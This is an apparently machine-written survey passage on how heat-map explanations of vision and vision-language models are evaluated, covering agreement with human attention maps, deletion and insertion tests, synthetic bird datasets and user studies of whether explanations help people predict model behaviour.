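Human maps are expensive, and SCR's result with nouns from the question and answer had suggested that a cheaper source could do almost as well. Qiao and colleagues had trained a network to predict the maps people would make. In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) trained a small image classifier using maps from WeCLIP+, a vision-language system that highlights whatever part of an image matches a short prompt.

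The classifier had to recognise handwritten digits in two datasets with built-in shortcuts. In ColoredMNIST, each digit has its own colour during training, and the test reverses the colours. In DecoyMNIST, a grey patch near the edge of the image reveals the digit. The machine-made map of the relevant area came from the prompt "digit". For the first 11 or 13 of 30 passes through the data, the classifier learned only to match its heat map to this map. It then learned to classify while still matching the maps.

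| Training | ColoredMNIST | DecoyMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 0.1 | 52.8 |
| Maps from WeCLIP+ | 64.88 | 96.19 |
| Best method using human annotations | 50.93 | 99.0 |

A classifier that ignored colour and guessed at random would score about 10% on ColoredMNIST, so the one that scored 64.88% had learned something about shape. However, the maps still relied on some human knowledge. For DecoyMNIST, Yang and colleagues included the shortcut, "corner patch", in the list of background words they gave WeCLIP+. For ColoredMNIST, they reduced the maps to the outlines of the digits because they wanted the classifier to use shape.

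They report no control with random maps. In DecoyMNIST, where the patches are at the edges, any map that highlights the middle of the image might steer the classifier away from them. Training with a central blob as the map would show how much of the gain depends on WeCLIP+ finding the digit.

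## Whether agreement with people shows what the model used

Two things happen before anyone can compare a heat map with a human map. The model uses some parts of the image to reach its answer, and then an explanation method estimates which parts those were. Agreement with people depends on both:

| | The method is accurate | The method's maps don't depend on what the model used |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the evidence people marked | High agreement | High if the method tends to highlight what people mark, otherwise low |
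| The model used other evidence | Low agreement | The same as in the row above |

High agreement scores, like low ones, are ambiguous. The invented classifier recognises grebes from the lake and hardly uses the bird. An explanation method that always highlights the most prominent object would highlight the bird anyway, and so agree well with people. Researchers therefore need evidence other than agreement to tell whether a method is accurate.

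### Six explanations of one model

In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) compared the VQA-HAT maps with six kinds of heat map that all explained the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 32B. Shen kept only open-ended questions with maps from at least three workers, and averaged the workers' maps.

GLIMPSE is Shen's own attribution method. A model like Qwen2.5-VL writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and dozens of attention layers contribute to each token. GLIMPSE combines them in three steps:

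1. Within each layer, multiply every attention weight by its gradient and keep only the positive results. A weight then counts only if increasing it would make the token more likely.
2. Combine the layers, giving more influence to later layers and to those with larger gradients.
3. Average the maps for all the tokens in the answer, giving more influence to tokens that the model was confident about and that relate closely to the question.

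Besides rank correlation, Shen used normalized scanpath saliency (NSS). Like AiR-E, it measures how many standard deviations a heat map's values are above the map's average, but at the places people marked most strongly instead of in boxes around objects. If $B$ is the set of those places, $R_i$ is the heat map's value at place $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole heat map, then

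$$\text{NSS} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Shen took the top 5% of each human map as $B$. A score of 0 is chance.

| Method | Rank correlation | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, averaged over layers | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| Attention rollout, which traces attention through successive layers | -0.010 | -0.082 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.267 |
| TMME, which combines attention and gradients, all layers | -0.153 | -0.205 |
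| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.591 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 1.014 |

Raw attention has almost no rank correlation with the human maps but a clearly positive NSS. Its values are fairly high where people sharpened most, but their order over the rest of the image is close to arbitrary, which lowers the rank correlation without affecting NSS.

The model was the same throughout, so the differences between methods can't come from it. Restricting TMME to the last 12 layers raised its correlation from -0.153 to 0.171. Removing GLIMPSE's preference for later layers lowered its correlation from 0.250 to -0.167. A negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model uses different information from people, because changing how the explanation is calculated can produce one.

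GLIMPSE leads the methods it was compared with, but its correlation is about the same as those of the VQA models from 2016, and a blob in the middle of the image scored 0.458 in the study of those models. Shen gives no score for a central blob on the newer selection of questions. Shen reports the best-performing settings and compares settings only by their agreement with the human maps. If Shen chose the settings by that agreement, the result partly reflects tuning, although most settings made little difference.

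### A correlation of the opposite sign

Shen presents the result as an answer to *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, which had reported correlations of -0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and -0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision on the same dataset. That study finds its heat maps by optimisation. If $f$ is the model's score for the words in its answer that depend most on the image, the method searches for a highlighted area $H$ that minimises

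$$f(\text{image with } H \text{ blurred}) - f(\text{only } H \text{ sharp}) + \text{penalty}(H)$$

The penalty discourages large or ragged areas. The best $H$ is a small region that makes the answer unlikely when blurred and likely when it is the only sharp part of the image.

Shen suggests that the negative correlations may be artifacts of this preference for sparse maps. That would also help explain why the model's maps in the study overlapped the human ones by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A map that marks 1% of a photograph, entirely inside a 30% region that people marked, has an overlap of only about 0.03. But sparsity alone doesn't explain a negative rank correlation. A map that ranks a few well-placed cells first and the rest in arbitrary order should score slightly above zero. Something must have made the model's maps consistently rank the areas people sharpened below those they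 left alone, and neither paper identifies the cause.

Shen concludes that vision-language models are not intrinsically misaligned with people and have "simply been viewed through the wrong lens". This reasoning is circular if the only evidence for a better method is that its maps look more human. Shen also acknowledges that the comparison involves a different model and possibly different questions from VQA-HAT. The different model could matter a good deal, because the earlier study found that changing a model's vision component significantly altered its heat maps (p = 0.0008), whereas changing the size of its language component did not (p = 0.121). Someone would have to run both methods on the same model and questions to settle the dispute.

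The earlier study's researchers also disagree on a more basic point. They regard a model's focus as a fact about the model that doesn't need to match human attention. On that view, the -0.20 result is interesting but doesn't test the heat map, which should be tested by checking whether changing the highlighted regions changes the output.

### Deleting and inserting evidence

Both studies use deletion and insertion tests for this. Shen's version works as follows:

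1. Record how likely the model finds its original answer when it receives the intact photograph, and again when it receives a fully blurred one.
2. Rank the patches of the photograph by their values in the heat map.
3. For deletion, remove the highest-ranked patches from the photograph a few at a time. For insertion, start with the blurred photograph and restore the same patches in the same order.
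4. After each change, measure the likelihood of the original answer again.
5. Plot the results and take the average height of the curve.

If $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer, the height of the curve for an altered photograph $x'$ is

$$c(x') = \frac{\ell(x') - \ell(x_{\text{blurred}})}{\ell(x) - \ell(x_{\text{blurred}})}$$

which is 1 for the intact photograph and 0 for the blurred one. A good heat map has a low deletion score, because the answer quickly becomes unlikely, and a high insertion score, because the answer quickly becomes likely again.

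In an invented example, two heat maps disagree about which patches matter:

| Patches removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map highlighting the racket | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Map highlighting the crowd | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

Shen ran the tests on all six methods and also on the human maps, treating them as if they were explanations of the model:

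| Source of the map | Deletion, first 30% (lower is better) | Insertion, first 5% (higher is better) | Insertion, first 30% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.723 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | 0.901 | -0.089 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.782 | 0.027 | 0.251 |
| TMME, all layers | 0.896 | 0.078 | 0.194 |
| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.719 | -0.005 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.617 | 0.134 | 0.424 |
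| People | 0.589 | 0.149 | 0.502 |

The human maps came first in every column of this table and in the three columns of Shen's results that it leaves out. Workers made these maps in 2016 by sharpening photographs, without any knowledge of Qwen2.5-VL, yet the maps predicted what would change the model's answers better than methods that analyse its internal values.

### What the human maps' win supports

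The result supports the assumption that a good model uses much the same evidence as people, at least for this model, on average, and for questions like those in VQA-HAT. Raw attention and Grad-CAM do poorly both at matching people and at finding patches that affect the answer. The most likely explanation for their low correlations is therefore that they misidentify the model's evidence, which is fairly similar to what people use.

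In Shen's results, agreement with people also appears to be a useful guide to faithfulness. Shen does not calculate the rank correlation between the six methods' agreement with people and their deletion results at 30%, but the two tables give 0.89, and 0.94 for insertion. Six methods and one model are a small sample, and several of the methods are closely related. Annotators' ratings of image-classifier explanations had almost no correlation with tests of this kind, so the pattern may not extend beyond VQA-HAT.

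However, a worker's map is the same for every model, so it can't show how two models differ. The averages may also hide many photographs in which the model did something unusual. The human maps did well because most of the evidence the model needed was where people had found it, not because the maps contain information about the model.

Smooth, compact maps may also have an advantage in deletion tests even if they are no more accurate. Suppose a heat map's highest values are scattered over a third of the patches in a racket, while a worker has rubbed over the whole racket. Deleting the worker's patches removes the racket, but deleting the scattered ones leaves enough of it to recognise. A control with compact blobs, placed at random or in the middle of the photograph, would show how much this matters, but Shen doesn't report one.

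A more general weakness is that the altered photographs are unlike those the model was trained on. Removing a patch may lower the model's confidence because the patch contained evidence or because the photograph now has a gap in it. The negative insertion scores seem to result from this problem. When the 5% of patches that attention rollout ranked highest were restored, the model gave its answer a lower probability than when the whole photograph was blurred. The restored patches may have been misleading, as Shen supposes, but having a few sharp squares in a blurred scene may also lower the probability.

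The choice of replacement also affects the scores. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* reports that its method had an insertion score of 0.811 on one benchmark with a blurred background and 0.644 with a blank one. That difference is twice the gap between GLIMPSE and the human maps at 30%. The study's heat maps also do much better than Grad-CAM's on these tests, with a deletion score of 0.366 against 0.679 (lower is better). But the method searches for maps that do well on deletion and insertion, so good scores on those tests can't independently confirm the maps.

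Some answers barely depend on the photograph, so no heat map of it can explain them. On one benchmark, a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's answers lost less than 30% of their probability when the researchers blurred the entire image. They excluded such cases from their main analysis and kept 34% to 47% of the questions in each benchmark.

### The tennis court

Shen shows a photograph for which the human map and the GLIMPSE map are negatively correlated, although the model's answer is correct. The question is "What type of court is this?" The human map highlights the player. The model answers that it is a clay tennis court, mentioning the orange surface and the lines, and GLIMPSE highlights both. Shen interprets this as the model using different but equally good evidence, the case in the bottom-left cell of the table at the start of this section.

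The model's evidence is arguably better than people's, since the colour of the ground, unlike the player, shows that a court is clay. But the human map may not show what people used. A large orange surface is still orange when blurred, so a worker could have recognised the clay immediately and sharpened only the player to confirm the sport.

The GLIMPSE map is also less conclusive than it looks. It averages over every token in the response, including "orange surface" and "lines". Those words would make the map highlight the ground even if the model had chosen "clay" for another reason, such as clay being a common answer to questions about courts. Recolouring the surface blue and asking again would test this. If the model still answered "clay", its stated reason would not be the cause of its answer.

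In another of Shen's examples, the question is whether people in a boat are going forward or backward. The human map covers the body of the boat, while GLIMPSE highlights the oars and the splash. Here too, the model's answer is correct and the correlation between the two maps is negative.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of 50,500 computer-drawn images of 50 invented bird species. The birds have removable parts, which avoids the problem of altering real photographs. Each species is a particular combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail, chosen from a small set of designs. A person with practice identified the species in 97.4% of the test images.

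The researchers also removed random parts from the birds in half the training images, so the training data includes birds without beaks. They can then use the drop in the model's score when a part is removed as the reference for that part's importance, without annotators.

To test a heat map, the researchers add up its values within each part and compare the totals with the drops. Their correctness score is

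$$\text{correctness} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation across the test images, so 0.5 means no relation. The table converts some of the published scores back to correlations. RISE and Grad-CAM appeared earlier, and the other two methods use gradients at the level of pixels.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
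| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The 0.58 for RISE is the highest correlation among the 24 combinations of model and method. Grad-CAM is fairly accurate for VGG16 but nearly useless for ranking parts by their importance to ResNet-50, although both models identify at least 99% of the birds. Researchers therefore can't assume that an explanation method that is accurate for one model will be accurate for another.

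Methods did better on completeness, which mainly tests whether the parts they highlight are enough to identify the bird and whether removing those parts changes the prediction. Grad-CAM scored 0.91 out of 1 for VGG16 and 0.74 for ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods tend to find the important areas but can't reliably measure how important each one is. That matters for comparisons based on rank correlation, which depend entirely on the order of importance.

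The reference is still an approximation. Removing one part at a time assumes the model processes each part separately, which Hesse and colleagues admit need not be true. With six kinds of wings and nine tails, a typical species shares both with only about one of the other 49, so a model may have more clues than it needs. Removing the tail might have little effect even if the model normally uses it. The researchers must also convert each kind of explanation into values for the parts. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) re-examines this conversion for networks that explain a label by pointing to similar patches in training images. The original conversion fills a whole rectangle with one value, so a rectangle drawn around the beak can also credit the eyes.

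### From drawn birds to photographs

Hesse and colleagues write that their findings "appear to translate well to real data", mainly because several of them match earlier work. They acknowledge that the dataset doesn't fully represent natural images and recommend testing methods on photographs as well.

The backgrounds in FunnyBirds contain no information about the species, so models learn to ignore them. For nearly every model, at least 99% of the background objects could be removed without lowering the score by more than 5%. These models use the bird, as people do. A classifier that relies on the lake, the case in which agreement with people is most misleading, therefore hardly occurs in the dataset.

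FunnyBirds remains in use as a test, for example in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) follows the advice to use photographs too, comparing methods on FunnyBirds and on thousands of ImageNet photographs with the same three model designs. Photographs have no removable parts, so the researchers divide each one into 16 squares and measure the effect of deleting each square on its own, in a setup designed to keep the altered images similar to those the model was trained on. They report the two sets of results separately and never average them. This is sensible because a square may contain part of a beak and some background, so a good ranking of squares doesn't imply a good ranking of parts.

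### Whether attention marks the evidence in newer models

Raw attention did poorly in Shen's tests, but recent results for other models vary widely. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component trained to find relevant regions. Hiding the regions this component attended to most reduced accuracy on a benchmark of small details from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%. The component's attention therefore clearly marks evidence the model needs.

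The evidence is less clear for ordinary vision-language models. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, studied three families of models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points, so the models did use information in those patches. But how concentrated the attention was did not predict whether the answer was correct (a correlation of 0.001 over 3,090 examples). A sharp heat map around the right object may therefore convince a reader without making the answer any more likely to be correct.

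A model can also attend to the right region and misinterpret it. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that vision-language models often attend to the relevant evidence while giving a wrong answer. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where the model attends to the correct region but the generated text gives it the wrong attribute. In these cases, the heat map could match a human map perfectly without revealing the error, because a location doesn't show how the model interpreted what was there.

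Researchers disagree about whether attention maps show what a model used. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, combine attention across all layers to explain answers about charts, and say that a deletion test validates the maps' causal faithfulness. Gröpl, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, object that attention maps may reflect how a model moves information around rather than the evidence behind its output. They instead measure how much each image patch affects the model's uncertainty about the next token. When they cropped the regions this method found and gave them to Qwen2.5-VL 7B as extra images, its accuracy on the same benchmark of small details rose from 73.30% to 86.91%.

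That gain shows that the method finds useful evidence, but not that the model used this evidence for its original answer. If a crop corrects a wrong answer, the model probably hadn't used that region properly before.

### Asking the model about strips of the image

*AnswerMap* (2026), published in September, does without both attention and human maps. It cuts a photograph into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips and shows each one to the model alone, asking whether the object or evidence in question is in it. If $p_i$ is the probability of "yes" for row $i$ and $q_j$ is the probability for column $j$, the value of the cell where they cross is

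$$M_{ij} = p_i\, q_j$$

This takes 16 questions and needs no access to the model's internal values, so the researchers could also run it on GPT-6-sol, a closed model.

They tested the maps in two ways. For the agreement test, they asked the model to point to an object and checked whether the map was high at that point, using the model's own answer in place of a human annotation. For the deletion test, they greyed out the eight highest cells in a 64-cell grid and counted how many correct answers changed. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. AUC is the chance that the map ranks the cell containing the model's point above a random cell.

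| Source of the map | Agreement with the model's point (AUC) | Answers changed, questions about text in images (%) | Answers changed, questions about objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion, which hides one cell at a time | 0.649 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| TMME | 0.656 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Random cells | 0.486 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

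The random cells are a useful control because they show how often an answer changes just because part of the image is missing. The paper says attention fails both tests. This is fair for questions about objects, but for questions about text, deleting the attended cells changed more than twice as many answers as deleting random ones. AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is small on that test (4.6 points with at most 400 questions) and falls below one point on the three other models.

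The attention results are a real example of the right-hand column in the opening table. Much of a model's attention goes to the same patches whatever the question, so the maps barely change when the question does. The average position of the attention located an object in 40.0% of cases, while always choosing the middle of the photograph did so in 40.5%. To check AnswerMap for the same problem, the researchers gave it a blank image or a photograph from another example. Its agreement with the model's original point fell to about chance, so its maps depend on the image.

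Pointing and answering questions about strips are both ways of asking the model where something is. Their agreement shows that the model is consistent, but not that it used that place when it answered the original question. The deletion test is better evidence of use, though greyed-out cells again make unnatural images. The maps can also highlight empty places. If a photograph has one truck at the top left and another at the bottom right, their rows and columns also cross at the top right and bottom left, so the map highlights those places too.

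AnswerMap can be applied to a model's mistakes, which human maps can't explain. On a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the picture, the model wrongly answered "yes" 223 times. Deleting the region that AnswerMap highlighted stopped the model from answering "yes" in 69.5% of these cases, compared with 11.2% for a random region. Something in the highlighted regions apparently led the model to report objects that weren't there.

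## Whether explanations help people predict the model

A deletion test can show that a map marks evidence the model needs, but not whether people learn anything from it. Some researchers therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps a person predict what the model will do, a standard called simulatability. For example, if a heat map showed readers that the invented classifier relied on the lake, they could predict that it would miss a grebe standing on grass.

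Testing whether explanations help people predict the model doesn't require annotated explanations. Researchers show people new inputs, ask them to predict the model's outputs, and compare the predictions with what the model does. If they ask people to predict only whether the model will be right, they also need the correct answers.

### Fifty examples or a heat map

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested HieCoAtt, one of the two systems whose attention Das and colleagues had compared with the human maps. They gave Mechanical Turk workers two tasks. In failure prediction, workers saw a photograph and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. In knowledge prediction, they chose the exact answer they expected from the model's list of 1,000. Workers did not see the model's answer before predicting.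 Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) point out in an earlier version, *It Takes Two to Tango*, that anyone who saw the answer could check it against the photograph.

Each of the 280 workers saw one question, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?", paired with 100 photographs, for a total of 28,000 responses. After each of the first 50 predictions, some workers learned whether the model had been right or what it had answered. The results come from the last 50 photographs, for which no one received feedback.

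| Task | No feedback (%) | With feedback (%) | A simple rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model be right? | 62.66 | 75.75 | 58.29 (always say "right") |
| What will it answer? | 21.27 | 51.11 | 31.43 (its most common answer to that question) |

Feedback raised accuracy by 13.09 points on the first task and 29.84 on the second. Workers learned, for example, that the model usually answers "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph shows, and that it answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime". In knowledge prediction, the researchers paired questions with random photographs, so many of the questions didn't fit the photograph. The model still answers such questions, and may name an activity when asked what people are doing in a photograph with no people.

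Other workers also saw one of three explanations: bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers (without naming them), its attention over the image and the question, or a Grad-CAM map. None made a statistically significant difference to either task. This held whether workers saw the explanations throughout, only during training with feedback, or only in the test without feedback.

The confidence bars probably contained little useful information. A small network trained to predict failures from the same five numbers reached only 61.43%, barely better than always saying "right". The Grad-CAM maps seem to have contained more information, because a network that received them along with the question reached 73.14%, compared with 65% for one that received ordinary image features instead. But those networks learned from a large share of the VQA validation set, whereas a worker had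 50 examples. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also mention that they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations when they tried the tasks themselves.

The null result doesn't rule out a small benefit. If the researchers divided the workers evenly among the two tasks and every combination of feedback and explanation, each group had about 13 workers and 650 test predictions. The standard error of a difference in failure prediction would then be at least 2.4 points, so the study could easily have missed a gain of less than about 5 points. It also covered only seven questions and one model from 2016. Feedback was unusually effective because each worker saw the same question 100 times, which left less room for explanations to improve predictions.

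### A study in which explanations helped

Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, found that explanations helped in a similar task. Ninety participants predicted whether a VQA system would answer correctly, completing 10,513 trials in sessions of up to an hour. After each prediction, they saw the correct answer and the system's top five answers with their probabilities.

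The participants were in six groups of 15. A control group never saw explanations. The other groups saw attention maps, attention maps they could redraw to change the system's answer, attention to whole objects, a "semantic" combination of boxes, object relationships and sentences, or all of these. These five groups alternated between five trials with explanations and five without.

Participants who saw explanations predicted more accurately than the control group when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001). When it was right, the difference was not significant (p = 0.061). Seeing every kind of explanation was no better than seeing one. In interviews, some participants said that there was too much information or that the explanations conflicted. People who could redraw the attention map were more confident than the other explanation groups but less accurate.

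Several differences in design could account for the disagreement with the 2018 study. Alipour and colleagues used 3,969 different question-photograph pairs, so participants could not just learn how the system handled one question. They excluded yes-or-no and counting questions, where knowing the system's usual answer helps most. Participants also had to rate each explanation before predicting, which made them pay attention to it. The semantic explanations used labels and descriptions that people had written for the photographs, so unlike plain heat maps, they could name the objects the system had attended to.

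However, the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the test treated trials as independent even though each participant contributed 117 on average. If stable differences between people accounted for 2% of the variation, the 10,513 trials would carry about as much information as 3,200 independent ones. The amount of practice also varied, from about 275 trials per person in the control group to 56 in the group that saw everything.

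Helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped people predict the system. Participants who rated an explanation as more helpful predicted more accurately when the system was right and less accurately when it was wrong. Alipour and colleagues conclude both that the ratings confirm the explanations' effectiveness and that highly rated explanations became more misleading when the system failed. A simpler reading is that people rate an explanation highly when it makes the system look competent, and then predict that the system will be right.

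### Sensible maps for wrong answers

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021), supports that reading. It used 3,120 pairs of questions and photographs from VQA-HAT, which includes human attention maps. The researchers measured how sensible a model's attention map looked by its rank correlation with the human map, which they called relevance. The higher the relevance, the more often workers predicted that the model would be right.

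That strategy fails if the model attends to sensible places even when its answer is wrong. The average relevance was 0.32 for correct answers and 0.31 for incorrect ones. In one example, the attention map highlights a dump truck, but the model's answer is "pickup".

Ray and colleagues therefore added an error map. They trained a second network to predict whether the VQA model would fail, and used Grad-CAM to highlight the parts of the photograph that led it to predict failure. If the error map and the attention map both highlight the truck, the reader has reason to doubt the answer.

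They also proposed an automatic score for how helpful a set of attention maps should be. If $\bar{r}_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar{r}_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average relevance for correct and incorrect answers, the score is

$$z = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{right}} - \bar{r}_{\text{wrong}}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

For error maps, the sign is reversed. Ordinary attention maps had a relevance score of 0.4. A network trained to imitate the human maps produced maps with much higher relevance, but the score rose for both correct answers (0.57) and incorrect ones (0.54). More human-like maps do little to help a reader predict errors if they look about as human-like when the model is wrong.

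The study with workers compared four conditions. Accuracy combines how optimistic workers were with how well they could tell success from failure. The last three columns, calculated from the published accuracies, separate the two.

| What workers saw | Accuracy (%) | Said "right" when the model was right (%) | Said "right" when it was wrong (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.18 | 64.02 | 50.69 | 13.3 |
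| Ordinary attention maps | 56.87 | 63.16 | 50.44 | 12.7 |
| Most helpful attention maps by the automatic score, with error maps | 60.00 | 59.53 | 39.58 | 20.0 |
| Human-like attention maps, with error maps | 60.13 | 65.21 | 44.94 | 20.3 |

Ordinary attention maps did not help here either. The error maps helped workers distinguish success from failure, but overall accuracy rose by only about three points, or 2.5 standard errors if every prediction were independent. The 30% expected improvement claimed in the abstract does not follow from these accuracies. Accuracy rose most on the model's failures, from 49.31% to 60.42%, but part of that gain came from workers predicting failure more often in general, since they became less accurate when the model was right.

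The network used to make the error maps could predict failures with about 70% accuracy. Workers who were told its prediction and followed it would have done better than those who tried to infer it from a heat map.

Ray and colleagues report a correlation above 0.97 between their automatic score and workers' accuracy. They calculated it from averages over groups of examples, which removes most of the noise, so it is weak evidence of how well the score would rank two similar methods. They also show that the score can be gamed. Using the same central blob for every photograph scored 2.35, far above the model's own attention. Using a blob when the second network predicted success and a random map when it predicted failure scored 14.51. A reader could tell from this second set of maps when to expect a mistake, but not where the model found its evidence.

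### Huskies, leaves and foxes

In all three VQA experiments, some participants saw explanations while making the predictions that were scored, so an explanation could give away the output. For example, if a coloured dot stood for "wolf", participants could predict the output perfectly without learning how the classifier works. Colin and colleagues prevented this by showing explanations only during training, so participants had to learn something they could apply to new images.

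Their experiment had 1,150 participants, each of whom saw one kind of explanation or none. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. If $\psi^{(K)}$ is a person who has studied $K$ images with explanations, $\psi^{(0)}$ is a person trained on the same images without them, and $f$ is the classifier, then

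$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

A score above 1 means the explanations helped. A control group saw heat maps that showed generally eye-catching areas and did not depend on the classifier. The table combines the three sessions.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
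| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In the husky test, participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's outputs in the final session, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations. The classifier relied on the background, which a heat map can reveal. No method helped in the fox test. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because heat maps show where the evidence is but not what the classifier found there. Knowing that the classifier used the ears doesn't help much if the two species' ears look alike. In their data, methods were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more similar, but they tested only three pairs of classes, so other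 differences between the tests could explain this.

They also found that a method's score on a deletion test did not predict its usefulness, and some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. They cite earlier work in which scores for agreement with human annotations did not correlate with how much the methods helped people make decisions. Neither of these usual automatic measures can therefore replace asking people to predict the model's output.

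### Choosing images that can expose a false explanation

Good predictions do not guarantee a true explanation. Suppose that the invented classifier labels every bird on a lake a grebe, and that a reader wrongly believes it uses the beak. The result depends on the test photographs:

| | Ordinary photographs | Balanced photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grebes on lakes | 48 | 25 |
| Grebes on land | 2 | 25 |
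| Other birds on land | 48 | 25 |
| Other birds on lakes | 2 | 25 |
| Correct predictions by a reader who believes in the beak | 96% | 50% |
| Correct predictions by a reader who knows about the lake | 100% | 100% |

With ordinary photographs, people can predict the model almost as well from the false account as from the true one. The false account is also easier for a bird watcher to accept, so it might even score higher if people found the true one confusing. Colin and colleagues reduced this problem in the husky and fox tests by choosing examples so that the classifier got half of them wrong. This works when researchers can guess which shortcut to test, but a simplified account can still score well if it fails only in situations they didn't think to include.

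### Can people spot a defect in the system?

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, introduced a known defect into VQA systems that explain their answers in sentences. They secretly gave the systems greyscale versions of photographs, while 160 participants saw the colour originals. They used only cases where the system was right with colour and wrong without it. Half the participants saw only the answer, and half also saw the explanation.

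Participants who saw the explanations rated the system's colour recognition higher, although the explanations should have made it easier to work out that the system could not see colour. For the 2018 model by Park and colleagues, the average colour rating rose from 1.71 to 2.25 on a five-point scale, and ratings of its other abilities also rose. The systems often inferred a plausible colour from the context. For the answer "fall", one gave the explanation "the trees are green and the grass is dry", although its input contained no green.

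Comparing the explanations with human-written ones did not expose the defect either. The model by Park and colleagues had an average BERTScore of 0.71 with colour and 0.70 without. Participants noticed that the greyscale answers were wrong and gave the systems low marks, but the explanations raised those marks.

With newer vision-language models, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, asked people to judge whether an answer was correct when they could not see the image, as a blind user might have to. They gave some participants two scores along with the explanation. Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that another model confirms. Contrastiveness measures how much better the explanation supports the chosen answer than the alternatives:

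$$\text{contrastiveness} = \frac{P(\text{explanation supports the chosen answer})}{\sum_j P(\text{explanation supports answer } j)}$$

These closely resemble the two criteria that Hendricks and colleagues set for bird explanations in 2016, which were that an explanation be true of the photograph and mention what distinguishes the species. In one example, a model's answer is that a photograph was taken at noon, and its explanation mentions a clock and the shadows. The explanation doesn't include the time on the clock, and it supports "afternoon" almost as well as "noon", so its contrastiveness is only 0.57.

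Multiplying the scores together and showing the result raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 points over explanations alone on one set of questions. Their rate of accepting wrong answers also fell by 15.4 points. A random score did not produce this improvement. Changing the label on the score made little difference, which suggests that participants used the score simply as a forecast. Every group saw explanations, so the study shows the value of checking an explanation but can't show whether the explanation itself helped.

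A model's own predictions about its behaviour can be even less reliable. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) withheld part of the input from vision-language models, asked the models whether restoring it would change their answers, then restored it. The answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of 80 settings, so anyone relying on the predictions would have expected too little change. The median rate of change reached 70.1% for some tasks, while the median predicted rate never exceeded 9.6%.

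### Prediction is not the same as using the model

People using a model are rarely trying to predict its output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared prediction with a more realistic task, deciding whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI system explained its answer with either photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

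When 183 people predicted the system's verdict, they were right 64% of the time, whether the explanation used similar plates or ingredients. In a separate experiment, 65 people made their own decisions with the system's advice. When the advice was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with ingredients, a difference that did not show up in the prediction task. Most people preferred the similar plates when predicting but the ingredients when deciding.

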